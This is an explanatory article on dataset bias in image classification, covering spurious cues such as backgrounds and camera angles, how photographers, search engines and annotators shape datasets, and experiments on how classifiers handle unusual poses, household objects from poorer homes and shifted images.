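# Dataset bias in image classification: typical viewpoints, backgrounds and other cues that classifiers learn

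## What does it mean for a set of photographs to be biased?

Dataset bias in image classification is a systematic difference between the photographs in a dataset and the photographs that a classifier will later have to handle. An image classifier is a computer model that takes an image and outputs a label from a fixed list, such as "fire hydrant" or "parking meter", usually with a score for each label. It learns to do this from thousands or millions of labelled examples rather than from hand-written rules, so it can also learn patterns that result from the habits of the people who took the pictures.

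People usually photograph fire hydrants upright, from standing height, on a pavement. The label is correct because of the hydrant's shape, but in a collection of such photographs the camera angle and the pavement may predict the label about as well as the shape does. A classifier that relied on the angle and the pavement would do well on nearly all of these photographs, but might miss a hydrant lying on its side in a warehouse.

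The angle is only an illustration, but a plausible one. *Objaverse* (2022), which presents a large library of 3D objects, describes forward-facing views as a persistent bias of datasets such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs whose common version has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Few people would photograph a television from behind, for example. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the hydrant's setting on Llama-3.2, a 2024 model from Meta that answers questions about images in words. The model recognised hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported a hydrant seven times as often in street scenes without one as in random images without one.

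### Training, and the test that shares its bias

A classifier contains a great many adjustable numbers, and training is the process of adjusting them. Given $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, standard training looks for the model $f$ that makes the average error as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the model's score for the correct label falls. Textbooks call this empirical risk minimisation. The formula contains images and labels and nothing about *why* a label is correct, so two rules that give the same scores on all $n$ images come out exactly equal. (Why training so often favours the pavement over the shape, when both would do, is a separate question.)

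Developers set some labelled photographs aside before training and measure the model's accuracy on them afterwards. This held-out test set helps catch memorisation, since a model that had only stored its training photographs would fail on new ones. But developers usually make the test set by splitting one collection at random, so the test hydrants also stand upright on pavements, and a model can score well whether it relies on the hydrant's shape or on the pavement. Only photographs of hydrants without pavements, or pavements without hydrants, can show which rule the model uses, and if the collection has few of these, the test set will too.

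*Shortcuts*, a 2020 essay in The Gradient, describes a toy experiment in which a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes appeared in other corners, it classified them by corner and got them wrong. Position and shape were equally valid solutions to the training problem, and a person would have chosen shape only out of a strong prior habit.

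The essay popularises a longer paper by the same researchers, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions, such as real use. An example would be the rule "if there is a pavement and something knee-high on it, say hydrant".

The hydrant's stout barrel, cap and side outlets are core features, meaning properties of the object itself that make the label correct. The pavement is a spurious cue, because it predicts the label in the training images without making it correct. It is also part of the context, which is everything in the image other than the labelled object, including the kerb, the parked cars and the storm drain. Camera angle is a spurious cue but not part of the context, because changing the angle changes how the hydrant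 itself looks. A classifier that relied only on the hydrant could still fail on a photograph taken from above if all its training images showed hydrants from the side.

Distribution shift is a change in the statistics of the images between training and use, as when a model trained on street photographs is used in a warehouse. A shift does damage only if it breaks something that the classifier's rule depends on. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a network trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs. It will probably handle similar pictures in colour, but it cannot label a fish if its training pictures included none. A change from dry pavements to wet ones might leave even the pavement rule intact.

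### Three claims that need different evidence

Calling a dataset biased can mean that the photographs contain a regularity, that a classifier uses it, or that this use causes errors in practice. People often treat these three claims as one, but a classifier may ignore a regularity in the data or use it without causing harm.

Examining the photographs alone is enough to show that they contain a regularity, whether or not a classifier uses it. For hydrants, one would compare the share of hydrant pictures that include a pavement with the share among all the other pictures. The comparison is necessary because a pavement that appeared in every picture would not help distinguish hydrant pictures from the rest. *Attribute Descent* (2022) measures a marked viewpoint bias in five categories of VisDA, a dataset for object recognition. Knives and skateboards, for instance, often appear from one oblique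 angle and tilted within the frame.

To show that a classifier *uses* a cue, researchers have to change the cue, leave the object alone and see how the output changes. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, did this with photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 labelled kinds of object. They erased one object at a time and had a second network fill in the gap. If a photograph shows a keyboard and a monitor, a sound keyboard detector should give a higher score to the version with only the keyboard than to the version with only the monitor. Averaged over the classes, the classifier failed this kind of test in 34% of cases, meaning that erasing some neighbouring object left a lower score than erasing the object in question. Both versions carry traces of the editing, so clumsy editing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The classifier's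 respectable score on ordinary COCO photographs did not reveal the problem.

The hydrant study is weaker on this point, because it compares different, unedited photographs. Hosseini and colleagues took pictures that all contained a hydrant, ranked them by how strongly an object detector registered a candidate cue, and compared the top hundred with the bottom hundred. Of the cues they tried, a storm drain made the largest difference for all five models they tested, with gaps of about 11 to 21 percentage points. But a photograph that shows a storm drain clearly is probably a close shot of the kerb. If the hydrants in the bottom hundred were smaller or half hidden, that alone would have lowered the scores of all five models, which judged the same photographs. The false alarms on empty streets are harder to explain away, since there is no hydrant to be small or hidden. (Unless the people who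 labelled the photographs overlooked some real ones. Hosseini and colleagues left three other kinds of object out of their false-alarm figures for COCO because of labelling gaps like that.)

Showing that a bias causes errors in practice requires labelled images from the place where the classifier will be used. The Gradient's essay describes a pneumonia detector that did well on chest X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others. In this case there is evidence that the training images contained a regularity, that the detector used it, and that this led to errors at new hospitals.

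Skin cancer classifiers show how the last step can be missing. Doctors sometimes circle a suspicious mole in purple ink, and researchers found that the ink raised one commercial classifier's estimate that a mole was malignant. The classifier therefore uses the ink, but it is unclear whether it should. If doctors keep marking the moles that worry them, the ink is evidence of a trained person's suspicion, and a classifier that uses it may be more accurate in the clinic. Gwern's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out that settling the question would require a field trial across hospitals with a follow-up of every patient.

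Shetty and colleagues hold a similar view of context in general. They accept that it helps people and machines recognise things in difficult images, but object when a classifier depends on it so heavily that it ignores an object in plain view. By that standard, a classifier for a camera that will only ever watch pavements could rely on the pavement with little harm.

### The tanks and the husky

Gwern's essay is mainly about the best-known story of dataset bias. In the usual version, the US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers collect 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train the network on half of them, and find that it sorts the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tries it on new photographs, and it does no better than chance. Someone eventually notices that all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the others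 on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

Gwern collected versions of the tank story going back to the early 1990s, looked for a primary source and concluded that it probably never happened. The citations lead only to other retellings. The versions disagree about the decade, the army, whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and whether the network relied on clouds, shadows or the way the film was developed. They also disagree about what went wrong. In some versions the network fails on photographs held back from the original set, which would be memorisation, not dataset bias.

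The most likely origin of the tank story is a question from the audience at a talk. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in 2013 that about 50 years earlier he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that the network was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. No evidence has surfaced that he was right. Gwern thinks the talk was probably about work by Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford, whose image processing included a step that discards absolute brightness. According to Kanal, the Army liked the results enough to classify them, and Gwern suspects that this is why no rebuttal appeared.

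Gwern thinks dataset bias is real but that the tale exaggerates it. Developers now routinely alter the brightness and colour of training images at random, and they usually start from a network already trained on a large and varied collection, so a classifier is less likely to rely on a crude cue like average brightness. When older classifiers trained on ImageNet's cars were tested on cars from another dataset, accuracy fell from 57% to 36%, a serious loss but not a total failure. Gwern also argues that if total failures were common, people would cite real ones instead of a fiction from fifty years ago.

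That last argument is weaker than the others. A company has little reason to publicize such a failure, and a partial loss like the hydrant's 13 points is easy to overlook when the test set comes from the same source as the training set. A deliberate re-enactment also weakens the point about pretrained networks. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, gathered pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days and used them to further train CLIP, a model that had already learned from a huge number of captioned images. The retrained model separated its training pictures perfectly. On a sample of 30 pictures from a less biased set, the half that it rated more tank-like contained more pictures without a tank than with one. Pretraining alone therefore does not protect a classifier when brightness is a perfect predictor. The re-enactment does not show how often people build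 such datasets by accident.

Classifiers do sometimes learn such incidental cues. Gwern quotes the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whose project tried to recognise 54 classes of insect. The specimens were kept in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed them one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day, so they could indicate the class. The classifier did surprisingly well until a saliency map, which marks the image regions said to have most influenced a prediction, showed that it was relying on the bubbles instead of the insects. Dietterich, who had heard the tank story, was mortified. He advises randomising the order of photography even when no particular bias is suspected.

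The other famous example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. In a 2016 experiment that Gwern quotes, Ribeiro and colleagues "trained this bad classifier intentionally", though people now often repeat the story as an accident. They wanted to find out whether an explanation method that highlights the influential parts of an image could help people spot a bad classifier, so they picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Their subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. After looking at ten predictions, two of them wrong, 10 of the 27 said they trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they also saw the highlighted images, 3 still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

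## How do photographs of the same object come to look alike?

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately used wolf photographs with snow in the background, but most datasets acquire such regularities unintentionally. A photographer picks an angle, a website or search engine offers some pictures more readily than others, and an annotator (a person who checks labels) accepts or rejects each one. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) named four kinds of bias that can enter during this process. Capture bias arises because photographers take pictures of an object in similar ways, selection bias because a dataset's makers draw on particular sources, and category or label bias because people disagree about where a class begins and ends. Negative set bias concerns the pictures that do *not* show the object.

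### The photographer's angle

People agree surprisingly well on how an object ought to look in a picture. Psychologists call the favoured angle the canonical view, a term from a 1981 study by Palmer, Rosch and Chase. *What object attributes determine canonical views?* (Blanz, Tarr and colleagues, 1996) describes the study's four experiments. In the first, participants rated 12 photographs of each familiar object, taken from the front, back, side and top and from the angles halfway between. In the second, they formed a mental image of an object from its name and said how much of the front, side or top they could see. In the third, they took a photograph themselves. All three methods led to much the same angle, usually an oblique one that shows several surfaces. In the fourth, people took longer to name an object the less canonical the view was.

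Blanz and colleagues asked participants to turn 3D models on a screen until they found the view they would put in a brochure for customers. For a model cow, most chose an oblique view from the left or right, only slightly above the ground. The brochure task is a useful test because people who choose photographs for a shop's web page have about the same aim.

One explanation of canonical views is that people prefer the angle from which they most often see an object. Another is that they prefer the angle that reveals most about its three-dimensional shape. In 2012 Mezuman and Weiss, in *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*, looked for the commonest view in hundreds of categories and found many exceptions to both. People usually see dogs from above, yet many of the favoured photographs are from the dog's own height. In over 60% of the categories the favourite was a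 plain side or front view, which can hide two of an animal's four legs. (About nine in ten of the categories they tried were mammals, so that percentage says little about hydrants.)

People often do not photograph objects as they usually see them, so a dataset of their photographs may not resemble everyday experience. This matters for training because a camera on a robot or a warehouse ceiling will record objects from many angles that photographers avoid.

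### What a search returns

Mezuman and Weiss also checked whether photographs on the web show the views that people preferred in the laboratory. They searched Google Images for 12 kinds of object from the 1981 study and sorted the top results by angle manually. For 11 of the 12, the most common view was the one rated best in the study or its mirror image. For the horse, the most common view was the one rated second best, with an average of 1.84 against 1.60 for the favourite, on a scale where 1 is best and the view from above got 6.36. They found similar patterns in Yahoo's results and in ImageNet, whose annotators had no instructions about angle.

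Torralba and Efros noticed that a search for "mug" returned almost nothing but mugs with the handle on the right, and that the object was nearly always in the centre of the picture. Because these pictures came from search results, we can't tell how much of the similarity is due to the photographers and how much to the search engine's ranking. Either way, a dataset built from such results will contain the same similarities.

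The choice of website also narrows the variety. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) compares three large collections: YFCC, with 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, with 12 million captioned images from across the web; and DataComp, with about a billion images. Flickr users upload photos of their outings, landscapes and friends, so YFCC has many outdoor scenes and people. DataComp has more product shots, logos and white backgrounds. A Flickr photo of a hydrant probably also shows the street and some passers-by, while a supplier's catalogue may show the hydrant on a plain white background.

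DataComp also has the fewest different objects per image. Zeng and colleagues suspect the cause is its filter, which keeps images that resemble ImageNet's. If they are right, the filter has carried ImageNet's 2009 preference for one clear object per picture into a collection a thousand times the size of the commonly used version of ImageNet, without anyone having to choose it again.

### The annotator's yes or no

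ImageNet's makers searched the web for pictures of each class, asked several workers whether each picture showed the object, and kept only those that a large share of the workers accepted. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that dataset makers often use this kind of vote to remove images that people do not easily recognise. A hydrant buried in snow up to its cap might fail the vote even though its label is correct. Label bias also arises at this stage, because annotators may disagree about whether to call something "grass" or "lawn", and some ImageNet classes have no exact definition to settle the matter.

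Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, studied how the annotators' vote affects the variety of images. They rebuilt ImageNet from LAION, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, by choosing pictures whose captions contained the name of the class and were close in meaning to its definition. The new dataset had 822,000 images in 915 classes. Models trained on ImageNet lost 5 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on it. In almost two thirds of the classes, the new pictures were clearly more varied than ImageNet's, and the models did worse in those classes.

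Their explanation fits in one line. Let $x$ be an image, $t$ its caption and $S=1$ the decision to include it. If the decision depends on the caption alone, then

$$p(x \mid t,\, S=1) = p(x \mid t)$$

When pictures are selected by caption alone, the selected ones are a fair sample of all pictures with that caption. For example, selected pictures captioned "the hydrant outside our house" keep the variety found among all pictures with that caption. The sample may no longer be fair when annotators look at the pictures themselves, because they can reject the ones that look odd to them.

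Some of the lost accuracy could instead come from captions that name things the picture does not show. CLIP's scores on the two sets were within two points of each other, which is evidence against this explanation, but CLIP had also helped to choose the LAION images, so the test is not fully independent. Better evidence comes from a later recreation of ImageNet's test set, which exists in stricter and laxer versions. Versions whose pictures had been accepted by a smaller share of workers were more similar to the LAION set.

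*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes how a team collected new pictures by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as it could. Models did markedly worse on the new pictures, and the team suspected that the subjectivity of annotation was the cause. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues measured again how readily people accepted each picture. A handful of votes per picture is a noisy measure, so two sets with matching scores can still differ in how recognisable their pictures are. Correcting for this accounted for all but 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy. If anything, the correction makes annotation look more important, because a difference in recognisability that a careful team had missed accounted for about eight points.

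### The pictures without a hydrant

A classifier learns to recognize an object partly from pictures that don't contain it. Torralba and Efros give the example of boats, which nearly always appear on water. Unless the dataset also contains many pictures of rivers, lakes and sea without boats, a classifier can learn to detect the water instead of the boat.

Torralba and Efros left open whether existing datasets have enough such pictures, since checking would take a huge amount of labelled data. They did test whether one dataset's pictures without cars are representative of those found elsewhere. They trained a car detector on each of six datasets, then tested it on cars from its own dataset and pictures without cars from all six. They scored the detectors by average precision, which measures how reliably a detector ranks real examples above everything else. Adding the other datasets' pictures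 lowered the score by 16 to 20% for three of the detectors, presumably because they mistook unfamiliar things for cars. The score of the detector trained on ImageNet did not fall, which Torralba and Efros attribute to the greater variety of ImageNet's pictures without cars.

Captioned web images may have a similar gap, since hardly anyone captions a photograph "street with no hydrant". This might partly explain why Llama-3.2 detected hydrants on streets that had none, although no experiment has tested it.

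### Name That Dataset

If datasets were fair samples of the same visual world, nobody should be able to tell which one a picture came from. Torralba and Efros tested this by training a simple classifier to name the source of images from 12 datasets, using 1,000 images from each. It was right 39% of the time, where guessing would give 8%. When they repeated the test on cars cropped from the images in five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Among the car pictures it classified most easily, those from one dataset tended to be side views, those from ImageNet tended to be racing cars, and those from a third often had small objects blocking the view.

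Thirteen years later, Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with YFCC, CC and DataComp, which are far larger and supposedly more varied. A modern network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse labelled examples without a time limit. As a control, Liu and He split YFCC at random into three pretend datasets. A network could memorise which dataset each training image belonged to, but it did no better than chance on new images.

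To find out what distinguishes the three collections, Zeng and colleagues removed different kinds of information from the images and trained a new network on each version.

| What the network received | Sources named correctly |
|---|---|
| The original images | 82.0% |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| A map of distances from the camera | 73.1% |
| A map of which kind of thing is where | 69.8% |
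| A one-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| One average colour per image | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

Even the average colour helps, mainly because YFCC's photographs are darker.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, think that the high scores come from resizing. The collections store images at different sizes, and shrinking them all to one size leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. They tested three networks trained to identify an image's dataset on meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. The networks attributed 75 to 83% of the textures to DataComp. Networks given only the traces of resizing scored 88 to 89%, better than networks given the images themselves. Such traces can also mislead ordinary classifiers. Saleknia and Sabokrou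 then grouped the images by content, without using the dataset labels, by means of a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. The groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time.

They conclude that the collections differ much less in content than the game suggests. They are probably right that 84.7% overstates the difference, but 47% looks too low. Grouping picks up the largest differences among images, such as people versus products, and could easily miss a smaller one that runs through all the groups. Zeng and colleagues got 63.8% from written captions alone, which carry no traces of resizing. Content may matter less in medical images. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that networks tell collections of chest X-rays apart mostly by brightness and texture, and only a little by anatomy.

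### From a recognisable dataset to a worse classifier

A classifier trained on a dataset will not necessarily suffer even if a network can perfectly identify which pictures come from that dataset. The darkness of YFCC's pictures helps a network identify them, but a hydrant classifier trained on YFCC can use brightness as a cue only if the hydrant pictures are darker or lighter than YFCC's other pictures.

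The game can also miss a harmful bias. If three collections all show hydrants upright on pavements, the hydrants will not help anyone tell the collections apart, but a classifier trained on any of them may still fail in the warehouse. Torralba and Efros remarked that capture bias might be similar across datasets.

Training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on another shows more directly whether dataset bias does harm. Torralba and Efros did this with six datasets. Average precision at finding images that contain a car was 53.4 when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they came from different ones. Both figures average over the same six test sets, so the drop cannot be due to some sets being harder than others. The size of the drop varied widely. Caltech-101, a collection of tidy single-object pictures, fell from 96.9 to 26.7, while PASCAL, whose cars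 appear at less typical angles, fell only from 35.2 to 32.6. The fall from 57 to 36 that Gwern cites is another result from the same experiment. These classifiers used hand-designed image features and 500 car pictures each, so the numbers are out of date.

Liu and He ran a modern version with six large collections. The collections have no shared labels, so the researchers trained networks to match two altered copies of the same picture, and measured the error on each collection. On every collection, the network trained on that collection did best. A mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, gave the lowest error on average. The gap therefore persists in larger datasets than those of 2011, but matching copies is a very different task from naming objects, and the experiment does not show how much accuracy a hydrant classifier would lose.

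All these collections come largely from the web, so a test that swaps one for another cannot show what is missing from the web as a whole. Finding those gaps requires photographs that someone went out and collected for a different reason.

### Household objects in 54 countries

The Dollar Street project sent photographers into homes to show how people live at different incomes. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used the project's pictures to test six recognition systems, including those of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The test covered 117 kinds of household item from 264 homes in 54 countries. Each system gave five guesses per picture, and human judges decided whether any was right.

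All six systems were less accurate on photographs from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with monthly incomes below $50 than for homes with monthly incomes above $3,500, with incomes adjusted for local prices. It was 15 to 20 points higher for homes in the United States than for homes in Somalia or Burkina Faso. The systems labelled a bar of soap in a Nepalese home as cheese, bread and other food.

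DeVries and colleagues suggest two main causes, both of which arise before any annotator votes. First, ImageNet, COCO and a third popular dataset contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations. Second, the datasets' makers searched mostly in English. A Flickr search for "wedding" in Hindi returns visibly different pictures from the same search in English, and some objects have no English name to search for. Country doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy, because accuracy also rose with income among the 2,221 pictures from India.

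Both the items and their surroundings differ, so the test does not show how much of the gap is due to each. A system may fail to recognize a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom because it relies on sinks and tiles, which would be a shortcut in the sense used so far. But a kind of soap that rarely appears in the training pictures would be hard to recognize against any background.

Some of the gap also comes from how the test is labeled. Dollar Street often labels things by their use, so the pots that keep food cool in a poor household count as "refrigerators", and a system that answers "pot" is marked wrong. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) reviewed the pictures using language models and found that on average 38% of the pictures under a label showed something with a different name, such as a straw mat under "bed". The percentage is rough because models did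 most of the naming and comparing, but refrigerators and beds were also among the classes with the widest income gaps in 2019.

Nwatu and colleagues then searched the collection using descriptions of what objects are for instead of their names, such as "object that provides a place to sleep" for "bed". This narrowed the gap between richer and poorer homes in the share of correct pictures found, by a median of 6 points with CLIP and 11 with SigLIP 2, a similar model from 2025. But with CLIP the descriptions found fewer correct pictures overall, so the gap may have narrowed partly because results for richer homes got worse. Combining the name and the use worked better, improving results for poorer homes and lowering them only slightly for richer ones.

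Better models have not closed the gap between richer and poorer homes by themselves. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well a model will perform on unfamiliar data, includes a test on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures. The models it ranks highest did better on homes of every income, but they gained more percentage points on the richer ones. The test covers incomes from $210 to $1,841 a month, so it leaves out the homes below $50, where the 2019 systems did worst.

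## Do classifiers recognise objects from unusual angles?

Training photographs don't need to show an object from every angle if the classifier can work out what the missing views look like. Someone who has only seen upright hydrants will probably still recognise one that a lorry has knocked over. To test whether classifiers can do the same, researchers need to rotate an object without changing anything else, which is easiest with 3D computer models.

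### Thirty objects in a 3D renderer

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Inception-v3, a Google classifier that gets 77% of ImageNet's test pictures right, on pictures of 30 detailed 3D models. Most were vehicles or things found in a street, such as a school bus, a park bench and a parking meter. When the objects stood upright and were seen from 12 directions and three distances, Inception-v3 named them correctly in 83% of pictures. The researchers then rendered each object three million times against a plain grey background, with random positions and rotations. Inception-v3 recognised the median object in only 3.09% of these pictures. Its accuracy ranged from 0.3% for the jeep to 50% for the umbrella.

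The 3.09% figure combines the effect of rotation with the effects of small size and cropping, so it isn't the share of angles from which the classifier can recognise an object. The ordinary views had the camera 4, 6 or 8 units away. The random ones spread the object evenly over a range 28 units deep, so in most of them it was probably smaller than in any ordinary view. Most of the correct answers came from poses close to the camera. Only the object's centre had to lie inside the frame, so a nearby bus could be half cut off.

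Small size and cropping are unlikely to explain everything, though. The researchers ran the same random procedure on three soccer balls, and Inception-v3 got about 95% of those pictures right. A soccer ball looks much the same from every side, so rotation hardly matters, but it shrinks with distance and disappears past the edge of the frame like anything else. (Its black and white pattern may also be unusually easy to spot. A volleyball and a ping-pong ball scored only a little over 50%.)

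In another experiment, Alcorn and colleagues separated the factors better by taking poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and changing one factor at a time to a random value. For the typical object, changing the pitch, which rotates it forwards or backwards, caused an error 83% of the time. Changing the distance caused one 81% of the time, and moving the object sideways 42%.

In the same experiment, the smallest harmful change was typically about 8 degrees for pitch, 9 for roll (tilting the object sideways) and 10 for yaw (turning it as a turntable would). The starting poses came from the random pictures, so many of them were probably close to the limit of what the classifier could manage, and each figure is the smallest harmful change among 100 tries. The figures therefore do not mean that an upright bus becomes unrecognisable when it tips by 8 degrees.

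Classifiers also misclassify real photographs of objects in unusual poses. The researchers collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified, then reproduced the poses with 3D models. When the original photograph looked unlike ImageNet's pictures, the classifier also misclassified 98.3% of the copies.

Classifiers may fail on unusual poses because photographers rarely capture them, so the training images lack these views. For a selection of misclassified poses, Alcorn and colleagues searched all the roughly 1,300 ImageNet training images of the same class and found none that looked similar. AlexNet and ResNet-50, two other networks trained on ImageNet, misclassified over 99% of the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong with high confidence. Both results fit this explanation, but the networks may also share a design weakness, in which case small changes even to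 familiar views could easily cause errors.

### Rotation on its own

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on 17 three-dimensional objects that ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright. They turned each object around one axis at a time and kept its size fixed. Every network did worse on the turned objects, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points (29.5 on average). Accuracy was lowest at 90 degrees rather than 180, perhaps because an upside-down or back-to-front object keeps more of its usual outline.

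A loss of 30 points is serious, but it is nothing like a fall from 83% to 3%. Part of the difference is that networks cope badly with several changes at once. When Abbas and Deny both turned and resized the objects, they could predict most networks' accuracy fairly well by multiplying:

$$p(\text{turned and resized}) \approx p(\text{turned}) \times p(\text{resized})$$

Alcorn and colleagues' figure may have been so low because their pictures combined rotation around all three axes with changes of distance and position. If a network was right about 60% of turned objects and 60% of resized ones, and the two effects were independent, it would be right about only 36% of objects that were both turned and resized.

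Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained on 300 million images, lost the least accuracy, 14.5 points. A smaller network trained the same way on the same images did no better than many networks trained on far fewer. SWAG, a group of networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, did not beat Noisy Student. So more data helped, but only in a large enough network. The training method may also matter, since Noisy Student's included randomly rotated pictures and SWAG's did not. A rotated picture can show a tilted bus but not its underside, and Noisy Student still made more errors when the object turned in depth.

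Abbas and Deny also compared turning only the object with turning the whole picture. Most of the weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, but the best networks did better when it turned with the object. The best networks were also the only ones whose accuracy on turned objects rose when the researchers removed the natural backgrounds. The researchers think an upright background helps the weaker networks, while a mismatch, such as an upside-down bus on an upright street, hurts the accuracy of the stronger ones.

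### Photographs taken to order

For *ObjectNet*, a more realistic test than images of a bus floating upside down, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph objects in their own homes. Each worker picked an object they had from a list of ten. The instructions described the object in a few words and didn't show an example, because an example might have influenced the choice. Software randomly chose a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), a camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. The worker's phone displayed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and an animation of the box turning into the required position. The worker carried the object to the chosen room, held it or propped it up to match the box, and took the picture.

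The ObjectNet team discarded almost half of its 95,824 photographs. Many showed an object on a computer screen, and many others came from workplaces where many people would have used the same background. The remaining 50,000 cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On these shared classes, six classifiers published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Seven people shown ObjectNet's pictures scored about 95%.

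The workers posed the objects accurately only to within about 20 degrees, and randomisation could not remove every bias. The dataset contains only indoor objects that a person can safely pick up, so it excludes objects such as fire hydrants.

Barbu and colleagues give a gap of 20 points for rotation, 15 for camera angle and 15 for background, but these are not shares of the total drop in accuracy. For each class, they ranked the four rooms used as backgrounds by the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet-152, then averaged the gap between the best and worst rooms across classes. They did the same for camera angles and rotations. This method exaggerates the gaps, because some room will come out best in every class by luck. With only about 40 photographs per class in each room, luck alone would produce a gap of more than ten points, on a rough calculation. The breakdown is therefore weak evidence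 about which of the three matters most.

Still, much of ObjectNet's difficulty probably comes from its unusual poses and settings, and not just from the look of pictures taken on a phone. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet pictures per class, which raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%. On eleven other datasets, eight pictures per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. If the difficulty came from something superficial that all ObjectNet pictures share, a few examples should have helped more.

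The datasets also differ in clutter. ImageNet's pictures usually show a single object, while ObjectNet's often show several, so a classifier may name the wrong one. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, drew a box around the right object in each of the 18,574 pictures from the shared classes and gave the classifiers only what was inside. This recovered 10 to 15 percentage points of the drop in accuracy that Barbu and colleagues had reported. When Borji ran both the full and the cropped pictures through the same code, the gain was 20 to 30 points, because the classifiers' scores on full pictures were lower with that code than Barbu and colleagues had reported. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

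On the smaller estimate, 25 to 35 points of the drop remain. Borji calculated that even a gain of 25 points on top of the best original scores would leave a gap, and concluded that the classifiers still do very badly on ObjectNet. Cropping removes clutter, but it also makes the object fill the picture, as it typically does in ImageNet, so some of the recovered points may come from the object's larger size. Some of the remaining drop may be due to things other than pose, such as poor lighting or an odd-looking teapot.

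Abbas and Deny found a much smaller effect in another set of real pictures. They compared accuracy on about 10,000 images from CO3D, a collection of videos filmed by people walking around ordinary objects, with accuracy on pictures from the 2019 recreation of ImageNet's test set. Accuracy on CO3D was only 5.2 points lower on average, and four networks trained on very large datasets did almost equally well on both. A person walking around a chair films its back and sides, but seldom its underside. The 5.2-point figure is probably the better guide for a robot that drives around upright furniture, though the 29.5 points for rendered objects may be closer for one that has to sort a heap of fallen chairs.

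### Small objects and objects near the edge

Photographers also tend to put the subject in the middle and fill the frame with it. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) marked the dogs' eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly every picture was a centred close-up of the face.

They then tested how well networks tolerate tiny changes of position. They shrank each picture to about 100 pixels across, put it in a larger black frame and moved it by one pixel, which no person would notice. In some networks, the top guess changed almost 30% of the time, though a changed guess was not necessarily a new error, since the first guess may also have been wrong. When the picture nearly filled the frame, as in training, the guess changed about 10% of the time.

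This is surprising because convolutional networks apply the same detectors at every position in the picture, so if a hydrant moves, the responses should move with it. But to save computation, most of these networks keep the responses at only some positions, for instance every second one. If a network keeps only the even-numbered positions, a detector that responds only when a hydrant's cap is exactly at its centre loses its response when the cap sits on an odd-numbered pixel. By its last layers, one of the networks in the test kept only one position in 60 in each direction, so its design guarantees the same answer for only one in $60^2$, or 3,600, of the possible shifts.

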